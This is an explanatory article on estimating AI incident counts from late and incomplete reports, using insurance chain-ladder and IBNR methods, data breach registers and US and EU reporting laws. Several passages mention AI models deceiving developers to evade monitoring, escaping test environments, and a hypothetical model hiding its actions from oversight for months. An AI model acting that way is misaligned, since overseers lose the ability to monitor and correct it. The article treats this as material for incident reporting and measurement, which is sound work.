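# Estimating AI Incident Frequency from Late and Incomplete Reports: Methods from Insurance Reserving and Data Breach Notification

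## Why recent incident counts are too low

An AI incident, roughly as the OECD defines it, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. The OECD counts incidents with an automated monitor of the news. The other well-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, an open repository where human editors check each submission. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports 362 incidents in the database for all of 2025, but a six-month average of 326 incidents a month in the OECD monitor at the start of 2026.

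Incident counts leave out incidents that have not been reported yet or never will be. They miss the most from the last few months, the period a regulator usually wants to know about.

Insurers also have to deal with late reports. A claim for a December accident may arrive in March or three years later, and the insurer has to set money aside in the meantime. Researchers have applied insurers' methods to the data breach reports that US authorities keep on file. The same methods can be tried on AI incidents, where they work to a limited extent.

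### Four steps from occurrence to publication

On 5 April 2002 a hacker broke into a California state computer system that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 260,000 government employees. Nobody noticed until 7 May. That day the state controller's office shut off the machines and told a regional high-tech crime task force, which advised against telling the public because it would hamper the investigation. The employees heard on Friday 24 May, according to the Associated Press' *Hearing set on hacked state computers; employee groups complain* (2002). (The governor was on the payroll too, so he was a potential victim, as a sheriff pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*.)

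The incident occurred on 5 April, was detected and reported to an authority on 7 May, and was made public on 24 May. That was 49 days after it occurred, and for the first 32 nobody in the controller's office knew about it. Other incidents are delayed at different steps, and many are never made public. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, depict this as an iceberg, with undetected breaches at the bottom and publicly known ones above the water.

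An incident can't be reported until someone notices it. Bisogni and colleagues found that retailers and other ordinary businesses had the lowest rate of known breaches per firm of any sector they studied, yet hacking made up an unusually large share of those breaches. They suspect that these firms fail to detect many breaches, though they concede that the low rate could also mean hackers find them less attractive. An AI incident can be even harder to notice, because a chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice in private leaves no damaged equipment for others to find.

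After detecting a breach, a company investigates, asks its lawyers whether the law applies, and either drafts a letter or concludes that it need not tell anyone. In letters that four US states published for 2014, Bisogni and colleagues found an average of 44 days from discovery to notice and 102 days from breach to notice. On those averages, detection took more than half the time. Legal deadlines do little to speed up detection, since they generally run from discovery. Twenty US states now set a deadline of between 30 and 60 days for telling consumers, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026); the others use phrases like "without unreasonable delay".

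An authority that receives a report may not publish it. As of January 2026, 36 states required a report to a state agency, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a searchable public portal in only 21 of them. Databases compiled from the news also have backlogs. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that some concerned recent reports while others came from working through older material. A jump in new entries can therefore mean that editors processed more of the backlog, even if incidents did not become more frequent.

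### Why the newest periods look quiet

Suppose that incidents rise steadily from 100 in the last quarter of 2024 to 140 in the last quarter of 2025, and that they all reach the register on a fixed timetable: 20% by the end of the quarter in which they happen, 50% by the end of the next quarter, then 75%, 90% and 100% over the following three quarters. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

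| Quarter in which the incidents happened | Count at end of December 2025 | Count at end of June 2026 | Count at end of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| January–March 2025 | 99 | 110 | 110 |
| April–June 2025 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| July–September 2025 | 65 | 117 | 130 |
| October–December 2025 | 28 | 105 | 140 |

On 31 December 2025, the register shows incidents falling by almost 75% over a year in which they rose by 40%. Six months later, the counts for the same quarters show a rise to a peak in spring 2025, followed by a modest decline. By the end of 2026, that decline has disappeared. The apparent peak shifts with the date the register is read, so a company that introduced a safety measure in mid-2025 could, in good faith, have credited the measure with the apparent decline.

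Published counts of AI incidents also rise after the year ends. The 2024 AI Index chapter, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), listed 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition (Reuel, 2025) listed 233 for 2024, a 56.4% increase, which implies about 149 for 2023. The 2023 count had therefore grown by about 26 incidents, or a fifth, between the two editions. A footnote in the 2025 chapter warns that counts for earlier years keep changing.

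This also affects the growth rate. The 56% figure compares a fresh count for 2024 with a 2023 count that had an extra year to fill in. Comparing the two fresh counts, 123 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, gives growth of 89%. The second comparison is fairer, assuming the editors were equally quick in both years.

### What insurers mean by IBNR

An insurer that covered drivers in 2025 owes money for all of their accidents that year, including those not yet reported. If its 2025 accounts include only the claims already filed, its profit looks too high, it may set the next year's premiums too low, and it will not have set aside money for the claims that arrive late. Actuaries call these late claims IBNR, for "incurred but not reported".

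Insurers must estimate losses that have been incurred but not reported (IBNR). *The Actuary and IBNR*, a 1972 paper by Bornhuetter and Ferguson that actuaries still use, quotes a New York law that required insurers to hold reserves for losses "whether reported or unreported". An insurer can usually estimate the cost of a reported claim from its file, but IBNR claims have no files, so the company "necessarily has to use statistical methods", according to *GIM6100* from HMRC, Britain's tax authority.

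Some actuaries use the term IBNR more broadly. Bornhuetter and Ferguson wanted it to include any later rise in the cost of claims already on file. Counting incidents requires only the narrow meaning.

The amount of IBNR depends on the **reporting delay**, the time from an incident's occurrence to its report. This delay is the time to detection plus the time from detection to report. For the California break-in it was 32 days, all of it time to detection, because the controller's office told the task force at once. The 17 days before the employees heard are a delay in publication. Bornhuetter and Ferguson describe property insurers for whom IBNR mostly covers the lag in booking November and December losses, and liability insurers who wait years. The **ultimate count** is the number of incidents from a given period that will ever be reported. For the last quarter in the table it is 140. The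 register held 28 of these at the end of 2025, and the other 112 were IBNR.

The **reporting propensity** is the share of incidents that anyone ever reports. The example in the table uses an assumed value of 100%, but the actual value is lower, often by an unknown amount.

### Late, never reported, or out of scope

"Underreporting" is a loose word for three errors, and a remedy for one of them does nothing for the others.

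Late reporting is the easier problem to correct. The reports eventually arrive, and an analyst who can't wait can use past delays to estimate how many are still to come. The simplest method is a calculation that actuaries call the chain ladder.

Waiting does not correct the count for incidents that nobody ever reports. Suppose the companies behind the table report only half of their incidents. Then 1,200 incidents happened over the five quarters, but the register still settles at 600. The delays in the register do not reveal the other half, because a report that never arrives has no delay to measure. Evidence of unreported incidents has to come from outside the register or from a change in the reporting rules. When Australia made breach notification mandatory, notifications rose by 712% on the previous, voluntary year. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) cite this figure in *On the evolution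 of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* to show how much the law affects which breaches come to light. It is hard to believe that breaches themselves rose eightfold in a year. If the share of incidents reported is low but steady, the reported numbers are too low but still rise and fall in proportion to the real ones.

Some incidents are also missing from the counts because no law requires anyone to report them. The EU AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health, property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to add lesser incidents and near misses. Small harms can add up to a large one, but someone has to write and read the extra reports. Other countries rely on older laws written for other purposes. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power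 Jurisdictions* (2026), an AI incident that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may then trigger no duty to report, "however severe its consequences". Statistical methods can't correct for this, so counting these incidents requires changing the definition of a reportable incident or using a different source.

The legal reporting threshold also determines what kinds of incidents a register contains. Washington State requires organizations to notify its attorney general of breaches that affect more than 500 residents, while Indiana requires notification of all breaches. Avanzi and colleagues found that 90% of the breaches in Washington's register affected more than 500 residents, compared with 7% in Indiana's. This difference does not show that breaches are larger in Washington.

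"Never reported" and "out of scope" can be hard to distinguish because the company often decides whether an incident is in scope. Many US states excuse a company from notifying if it investigates and decides that harm to its customers is unlikely. After adjusting for other differences, Bisogni and colleagues estimated that states with this exemption had 21% fewer publicly known breaches (the data were consistent with 3% to 35%). Some of the missing breaches were presumably harmless, but companies may have judged others in their own favor, and an outsider can't tell which.

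### Why data breaches are the closest parallel

A data breach notification law requires an organisation that has lost control of people's personal data to tell those people and, in many places, a state authority. California passed the first such law in the world, prompted by the payroll break-in, according to InformationWeek. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) carries the name of Steve Peace, the state senator who had announced a hearing into the late notice to employees. The governor approved it on 25 September, less than six months after the hacker got in.

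California's breach notification law took effect in July 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Personal Data Security Breaches* (2005) named it as a major reason people had become more aware of breaches. Other states followed, and South Dakota and Alabama were the last of the 50 in 2018, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States 2022 Report* (2022). The duty to notify the attorney general often came later than the duty to notify customers, starting in January 2012 in California and July 2015 in Washington.

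These attorney general registers suit the insurers' methods unusually well. Earlier studies of breach frequency mostly used databases that drew on several kinds of source, including the press, and they reached contradictory conclusions. Avanzi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the sources, because a database can grow when journalists take an interest, its compilers find a new source, or another state passes a law. A register takes reports only from the affected organisations, under a written rule that seldom changes much within one state. Eight states also publish both the date of the breach and the date of the report, which are needed to measure the delay.

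Companies dislike disclosing data breaches because it can hurt their reputation, and they mostly do so when the law requires it. AI developers have the same reason not to report incidents. But laws that require AI incident reports are recent and have not yet produced a long run of data, so most AI incident counts still resemble breach databases compiled from press reports and have the same weaknesses.

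### The assumption underneath

Every estimate of this kind assumes that the future pace of reporting will resemble the past. In the table, an analyst who knows that 20% of reports arrive within the first quarter can divide the 28 by 0.20 and get 140, which is correct. But if incidents have become harder to detect and only 15% of reports arrive in the first quarter, the register shows 21. Dividing by 0.20 as before gives 105, so incidents seem to have dropped by a fifth since the previous quarter when they actually rose. The analyst can't detect the mistake from that one number. This is a current concern for US data breaches, since Avanzi and colleagues found that the delays were lengthening.

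Researchers have begun to make such estimates for AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the distribution of reporting delays in the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and uses it to reconstruct when incidents happened, a method epidemiologists call nowcasting. The model also includes Google search data to help separate a rise in incidents from a rise in public attention.

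A new register has a more basic problem because it has no past data to estimate from. An insurer that has just entered the business also lacks a claims history, and HMRC notes that such companies usually use industry statistics, provided they have adapted them or can show that they suit their business. The obvious substitute for a new AI register is data breach statistics, but anyone who uses them has to argue that AI incidents come to light at about the same speed.

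## Choosing which incidents and dates to count

Mandatory registers of AI incidents barely exist yet. California has taken reports since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Before estimating how many reports such a register has yet to receive, an analyst has to decide which events qualify, which of an event's dates places it in a quarter, and whether a failure that hits forty companies counts as one entry or forty. These decisions can change the count by more than late reporting does.

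### What makes an incident reportable

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They identified seven choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reports are legally required, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The required closeness to harm probably matters most for counting incidents. Wei and Heim count both "harm events" and "near misses" (events that could have done harm but didn't) as incidents. Near misses tend to be much more common, so a register that includes them gives a statistician far more data.

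The three American states chose a narrow definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
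- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list, and KPMG (2026) treats the definition as common to all three states. These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed acts, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape from the developer's control.

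Only the deception clause covers near misses. Wei and Heim mention several harms at the start of their paper, including a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Neither seems to qualify in the three states, since nobody died or was injured and the losses were far below a billion dollars. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Yet according to an official statement, the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell below the threshold of the state's law, SB 53. California's register may therefore include few of the incidents that concern the governor.

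The duty also falls on few companies, because it covers only developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California and Illinois encourage reports about other models but don't require them. An analyst should mark those voluntary reports and keep them out of the main count, or else a change in companies' willingness to report will look like a change in safety. In New York and Illinois, the fines for failing to report (up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations) apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no such fine, so they may report less reliably.

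The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harms and a different set of companies. Its Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, as does a rights violation that injures nobody. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025, indirect harm can include harm to a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI reading of a scan.

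| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | At most 15 days from awareness |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as California | Same as California | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
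| Start of the duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; see below |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None in Article 73 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, on which Article 73 depends, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An analyst has to establish which start date applies to the systems in question before interpreting a quarter with no reports. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet this duty, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance by other means, according to METR (2026), an organization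 that evaluates AI models. Companies reporting to the same office may therefore follow different timetables.

The American dates are firmer. According to the privacy association IAPP, California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York adopted the RAISE Act on 19 December, then amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Its rules on published safety frameworks and outside audits do not take effect until 2028, but that delay does not apply to incident reports.

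California may soon change its rules again. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The present definition stands until the legislature acts. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, that California will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

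A wider definition would make the register more useful, but counts from before and after the change would no longer be comparable. If reports triple in the following year, the new rule may explain the whole increase. Recording which clause of which version of the law each incident meets takes little work if it is done from the start, and it lets the analyst continue the old series by counting only the incidents that would have qualified under the old definition.

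States could also stop receiving reports for reasons unrelated to safety. All three laws let a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one. New York would still get copies of the reports, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), but California's text doesn't require copies. KPMG also warns that federal policy may override some state AI laws or lead to challenges to them.

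### Harms that the definitions miss

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the way laws describe an incident can hide some harms however low the threshold is. It proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident should be escalated and applies them to ten incidents, some real and some constructed, that cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, psychological harm and interactions between several AI systems.

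The paper finds that escalation depends on definitions, the available data, and the logic that triggers a report. A gap in the definitions carries through to the data and the trigger logic. If the law doesn't recognize a certain harm, a company has no reason to log it, so it can't trigger a report.

The paper criticizes frameworks such as the EU AI Act and SB 53 for, among other things, assessing each incident on its own. Suppose a chatbot slightly worsens the depression of 20,000 users. No single conversation comes near a reporting threshold, but the total harm may exceed that of a reportable incident. The paper also criticizes rules designed for discrete events when the harm is ongoing. For example, psychological harm from months of conversation with an AI has no obvious date.

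The examples show that some harm goes uncounted, but ten incidents chosen by the researchers can't be used to estimate what share. The paper proposes monitoring a tolerance, as financial services do, which means setting an acceptable level for a harm and acting when a measurement exceeds it. The measurement would be a rate from a survey or usage logs. It would be better to report that rate separately from the incident count than to convert it into an invented number of incidents.

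### Which date starts the clock

Reporting deadlines look like limits on delay, and 72 hours sounds fast. But a deadline limits only the time after its clock starts.

In a hypothetical case, a model begins hiding some of its actions from its developer's monitoring on 1 March 2027. An engineer notices odd entries in the logs on 1 June, and on 21 June, after an internal review, the company concludes that this was a critical safety incident. If "discovering" in California's law means reaching that conclusion, the report is due on 6 July, 127 days after the behavior began. If the log entries already supported a reasonable belief on 1 June, New York's deadline is 4 June, 95 days after the behavior began. The company can meet either deadline because neither reporting period starts until at least 92 days after the behavior began.

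The choice of trigger affects whether the three weeks between noticing and concluding count toward the reporting deadline. Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, gives the California wording as "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", so a company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its review is over. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a slow review should delay the deadline less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this standard among the main differences between the California and New York laws. In the EU, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.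 If a model's effects are hard to trace, establishing that link could take most of the 15 days.

None of these reporting deadlines is counted from the date of the incident. If AI incidents resemble data breaches, where detection took up more than half of the average delay, most of the delay would remain even if every deadline were met.

To see where the time goes, a register needs five dates. The three states collect them as follows.

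| Date | What it marks | Collected by California, New York and Illinois? | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | The day the failure or behavior began | In part: one "date of the critical safety incident" | No |
| Detection | The day someone at the company noticed a problem | Not required | No |
| Determination | The day the company concluded that it had to report | Not required | No |
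| Report | The day the authority received the first report | Known to the office on receipt | No |
| Publication | The day outsiders could read about it | No rule to publish single reports | Only the date of the yearly summary |

"The date of the critical safety incident" is a poor field for an incident that lasts a long time. In the invented case, one company might honestly enter 1 March and another 1 June. If each reports on the last permitted day, the delay from 1 March is 95 days in New York and 127 in California, while the delay from 1 June is only 3 and 35 days. A reader of New York's file would conclude from the 1 June entry that developers catch deception almost immediately.

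California's deadline runs from the date a company discovers an incident, but the required fields don't include that date. Unless the company volunteers it in the description, the office can't tell whether the report arrived on time. The laws set only a minimum for what reports must include, so the offices could add the discovery date to their forms without waiting for the legislature. New York's regulator can also write rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

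The laws' purpose may explain why the forms collect so little information. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that timely reports are essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". An official responding to an emergency needs to know what is happening now and can phone the company for other details, which a statistician reading the report three years later can't do.

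An urgent report may not reach the office that keeps the register. When death or serious injury is imminent, the developer has 24 hours to alert an "appropriate" authority, which can be the police. California's and New York's texts make the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" this one, without specifying whether the developer must also report to the office that keeps the register. A careful office would ask for a copy of the urgent report, because otherwise some of the worst incidents could be missing from the register.

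Outsiders will get much less information about incidents than the state offices have. California's emergency office, Cal OES, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially on its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states' laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, but the incident reports give that transparency to the government rather than the public.

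Each office will write a yearly summary for its governor and legislature, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. An incident that occurred in 2025, was reported to California in November 2026, and was reviewed in February 2027 would therefore appear in the second summary. Yearly totals counted this way depend on how quickly the office reviews reports as well as how often incidents occur. The offices could avoid this by publishing a small table that counts incidents by the quarter they occurred and the quarter they were reported. The table would not name companies, but if there were very few incidents, the counts could still reveal which company was involved.

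Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which dates an incident report must include, so that depends on the Commission's reporting template. It also doesn't create a public register of reports, so for now the best dates available to outsiders are in the AI Incident Database.

### One failure, one incident or many

From 10 August 2016 to 9 March 2017, an intruder had access to payment card details in a hotel reservation system owned by Sabre, a travel technology company. Sabre disclosed the problem to investors on 2 May 2017 and told its hotel customers on 6 June, 300 days after the access began. Many hotels sent their own notices because they had the relationship with the guests. Some notices went out as late as 2018, and some guests received several about the same breach.

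Sabre's security failed once, but in a breach register that failure counts as a separate breach for each hotel company that had to notify people, because the reports come from the organizations with that duty.

The choice affects more than the total. Suppose that a state's register contains 60 other breaches that began in the third quarter of 2016, and that 48 of those had arrived by the end of March 2017. Suppose also that 40 hotel companies filed reports about Sabre after that. (The 60, 48 and 40 are invented.)

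| | Sabre as one event | One row per hotel company |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began in July–September 2016 | 61 | 100 |
| Share of them in the register by the end of March 2017 | 79% | 48% |
| Estimate for a later quarter with 48 reports at the same stage | 61 | 100 |

Using one row per hotel company raises the quarter's breach count by nearly two-thirds. The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem. Because the hotels all reported late, they make reporting in general look slow. An analyst who applies that pattern to a later quarter will add about 40 breaches that don't exist, unless another breach like Sabre's has yet to be reported. The margin of error will also be wrong if the calculation treats the 40 rows as independent, since a single break-in produced all of them.

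Counting events is suited to estimating how often systems fail, while counting organizations is suited to estimating how many were hit or how much work the regulator will have. A register can support both counts if every row has an identifier for the underlying event and someone checks new reports for a shared supplier.

AI could produce many cases like Sabre's, because thousands of businesses build on the models of a few developers. The state laws require the developer to report, so one model failure should produce one report per state, however many businesses it affects. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects frontier developers to operate in all three states and nationwide (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Adding up the three yearly summaries could therefore count the same incident three times, and outsiders would have trouble matching the entries because the summaries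 are anonymous. Under Article 73, the provider reports to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, so a fault that hurts people in five member states can similarly lead to five reports.

More sources are better than fewer, provided that someone matches duplicate reports of the same incident. Wei and Heim describe the US aviation regulator's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which draw on one main reporting system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Without matching, those duplicates would have been counted as extra collisions.

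### Cleaning the file before counting

Even a well-designed register contains rows that would distort an estimate. Most have an obvious fix, and the obvious fix is sometimes wrong.

**Supplementary notices.** All three states let a developer amend a report when it learns more. An amendment belongs in the original row, which keeps the date of the first report. Otherwise, a company that investigates thoroughly and files three updates appears to have had four incidents. An amendment can also correct the incident's date, for example when logs reveal that the behavior began in January, not April. The row then moves to an earlier quarter, so one quarter's count falls and another's rises although nobody has reported a new incident. If the company concludes that the incident never qualified, the count drops. The office has to keep dated copies of the file to track these changes, because overwriting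 a row erases its earlier contents.

**Negative and zero delays.** Some rows will have a report date earlier than the incident date, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. Often someone has typed the wrong year in January or swapped the day and the month. The written description may show the correct date. If it doesn't, the analyst should treat the incident date as missing but still count the report in the total. The analyst should also be suspicious of delays of exactly zero. They can be genuine, but they also appear when a company doesn't know when the incident began and enters the day it noticed. Automatic checks won't catch these errors, which make detection look faster than it was.

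Analysts who drop incidents with no occurrence date, because the delay can't be calculated, will underestimate how many reports are still to come. Companies are most likely not to know when an incident began if it went unnoticed for a long time, so dropping these incidents removes the longest delays. Recording a range is better than leaving the date blank. For example, "some time between August and March" narrows the date to three quarters. The analyst can divide the incident among those quarters in proportion to similar incidents with known dates, then check how much the result changes if it is assigned entirely to the earliest quarter.

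**Incidents older than the duty to report.** SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and its reporting section sets no earliest date for the incident itself. On a plain reading, a developer that discovered an October 2025 incident in February 2026 would have to report it. A developer that discovered the same incident in November 2025 would not, because the duty had not yet begun. The register therefore contains only those 2025 incidents that developers discovered after the duty began.

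The result can look like a crisis. Imagine 100 incidents in every quarter, all of which come to light on the timetable from the earlier example: 20% by the end of the quarter in which they happen, then 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% by the ends of the next four. A register that opens on 1 January 2026 and misses everything that surfaced before then will eventually hold these counts:

| Quarter in which the incidents happened | True number | Number that ever reaches the register |
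|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 100 | 10 |
| April–June 2025 | 100 | 25 |
| July–September 2025 | 100 | 50 |
| October–December 2025 | 100 | 80 |
| January–March 2026 | 100 | 100 |

Incidents appear to rise tenfold over the year, even though the actual rate didn't change. Waiting won't fill the gap, because nobody was required to report the missing incidents. Including the old incidents also makes reporting look slower than it is, because every one from the first quarter of 2025 took at least nine months to surface.

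The simplest remedy is to count only incidents that happened on or after the day the duty began. A register that will run for decades would lose little data this way. A year-old register may hold only a handful of reports, so the rule could remove a large part of its data, and an analyst may prefer a model that allows for the missing early reports. New York and Illinois will face the same problem from January 2027, when developers may start to report incidents from 2026 that they have only just discovered.

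## Estimating late reports when delays are stable

Once the dates are clean, an analyst can estimate how many reports are still to come by comparing recent quarters with older ones at the same age. The chain ladder does this with a few sums and ratios. Take an invented register of AI incidents that opened on 1 January and counts only incidents from that day on. It is now 31 December, and the register has filled up like this:

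| Incidents that happened in | Development period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (January–March) | 40 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Q2 (April–June) | 43 | 85 | 102 | |
| Q3 (July–September) | 49 | 99 | | |
| Q4 (October–December) | 54 | | | |

Actuaries call this a **run-off triangle**. Each row is an **occurrence period**, the quarter in which the incidents happened. Each column is a **development period**, the number of quarters since then, counting the quarter of occurrence as 1. The counts are cumulative. Of the incidents that happened in Q1, the register had 40 by the end of March, 80 by the end of June, 96 by the end of September and 100 by the end of December. The blank cells are for dates still in the future.

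### Filling in the triangle

Three quarters are old enough to have counts in both column 1 and column 2. Their combined total grew from 40 + 43 + 49 = 132 reports to 80 + 85 + 99 = 264. The ratio, 264/132 = 2, is the **development factor** for the step from column 1 to column 2. The calculation leaves out Q4, which has no second count yet.

Only Q1 and Q2 have counts in both columns 2 and 3. Their combined count rose from 165 to 198, a factor of 1.2. Only Q1 has both counts for the last step, and it rose from 96 to 100, a factor of 1.0417.

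The analyst then multiplies each quarter's latest count by the factors it has yet to pass through.

| Quarter | Reports by 31 December | Factors still to apply | Estimated ultimate count | IBNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 100 | none | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 102 | 1.0417 | 106.25 | 4.25 |
| Q3 | 99 | 1.2 × 1.0417 | 123.75 | 24.75 |
| Q4 | 54 | 2 × 1.2 × 1.0417 | 135 | 81 |
| Total | 355 | | 465 | 110 |

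Based on the 355 reports on file, an estimated 465 incidents will eventually be reported, so 110 are incurred but not reported (IBNR), nearly three-quarters of them from Q4. The raw counts drop by almost half between Q3 and Q4, but the estimates rise every quarter. Avanzi and colleagues saw the same reversal in real breach registers after 2020.

Adding up the counts before dividing gives busy quarters more weight, which matters when some quarters are small. Suppose Q1 had gone from 1 report to 6 in its second period instead of from 40 to 80. Its ratio would be 6, and the plain average of the three quarters' ratios would be 3.3, while the pooled factor would be 190/93, or 2.04. *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1999) allows both versions and also lets the actuary give an outlying ratio less weight, or none. That option would be useful for a quarter distorted by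 one supplier's failure, such as the Sabre breach.

*Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) rejects the impression that this arithmetic assumes almost nothing. Mack (1993) set out its assumptions in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*. The arithmetic assumes that a row's expected next count is its current count times a factor that is the same for every row, however the row reached its current count. It also assumes that the rows are independent of one another.

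The first of these assumptions is easy to break. Suppose a letter from the regulator prompts companies to file nine Q4 reports in December that they would otherwise have filed in January. Without the letter, Q4 would show 45 reports and an estimate of 112.5 incidents. The nine early reports raise that estimate by 22.5, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. This is a **calendar effect**, a rise or fall in the reports received in one period regardless of when the incidents occurred. The letter also breaks the independence of the rows, because it can speed up reports from every quarter at once.

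### The same calculation as a statistical model

The chain ladder produces one estimate per quarter, with no margin of error. Calculating a margin requires a model of how the counts vary, which is easier to write for the new reports in each cell than for the running totals. In the Q1 row, the new reports are 40, 40, 16 and 4.

In the usual model, the cell in row i and column j has an expected count of αᵢβⱼ. If the β's add to 1, αᵢ is the ultimate count for quarter i and βⱼ is the share of incidents whose reports arrive in development period j. The variance is φαᵢβⱼ, where φ is a constant. When φ is 1, the counts behave like a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a given rate. When φ is larger, the counts vary more, and the model is called an over-dispersed Poisson model.

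Fitting the model to the triangle gives β values of 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, and α values of 100, 106.25, 123.75 and 135, which are exactly the chain ladder's ultimate counts. The two methods agree because the maximum-likelihood fit is the one that matches every row and column total, and the chain ladder's projections match them too. For example, the fitted Q2 row is 42.5, 42.5 and 17, and the actual counts are 43, 42 and 17. Both add up to 102. The fitted and actual first columns both add up to 186.

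As *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) explains, dividing the number of reports received so far by the share expected by now gives the same α's. Here, α is 99/0.8 = 123.75 for Q3 and 54/0.4 = 135 for Q4.

A plain Poisson model usually underestimates scatter. *Generalized Log-Normal Chain-Ladder* (2018) attributes the extra scatter in insurance data to each cell being the total paid on an unknown number of claims of different sizes. Incident counts don't have that problem, but reports can still cluster because one broken AI model can produce several, and a company's lawyers may file a month's worth at once.

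*The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) builds this clumping into the model. Each cell has its own random disturbance, which raises or lowers its reporting rate, and the count is Poisson at the disturbed rate. The counts therefore follow a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + μ²/κ, where μ is the expected count and a small κ means large disturbances. With κ at 20, the variance is 1.2 times the mean for a cell that expects 4 reports and 3.7 times the mean for one that expects 54. The over-dispersed Poisson model would apply the same multiple to both. On counts of Australian motor injury claims, the plain Poisson model fitted far worse than the negative binomial model.

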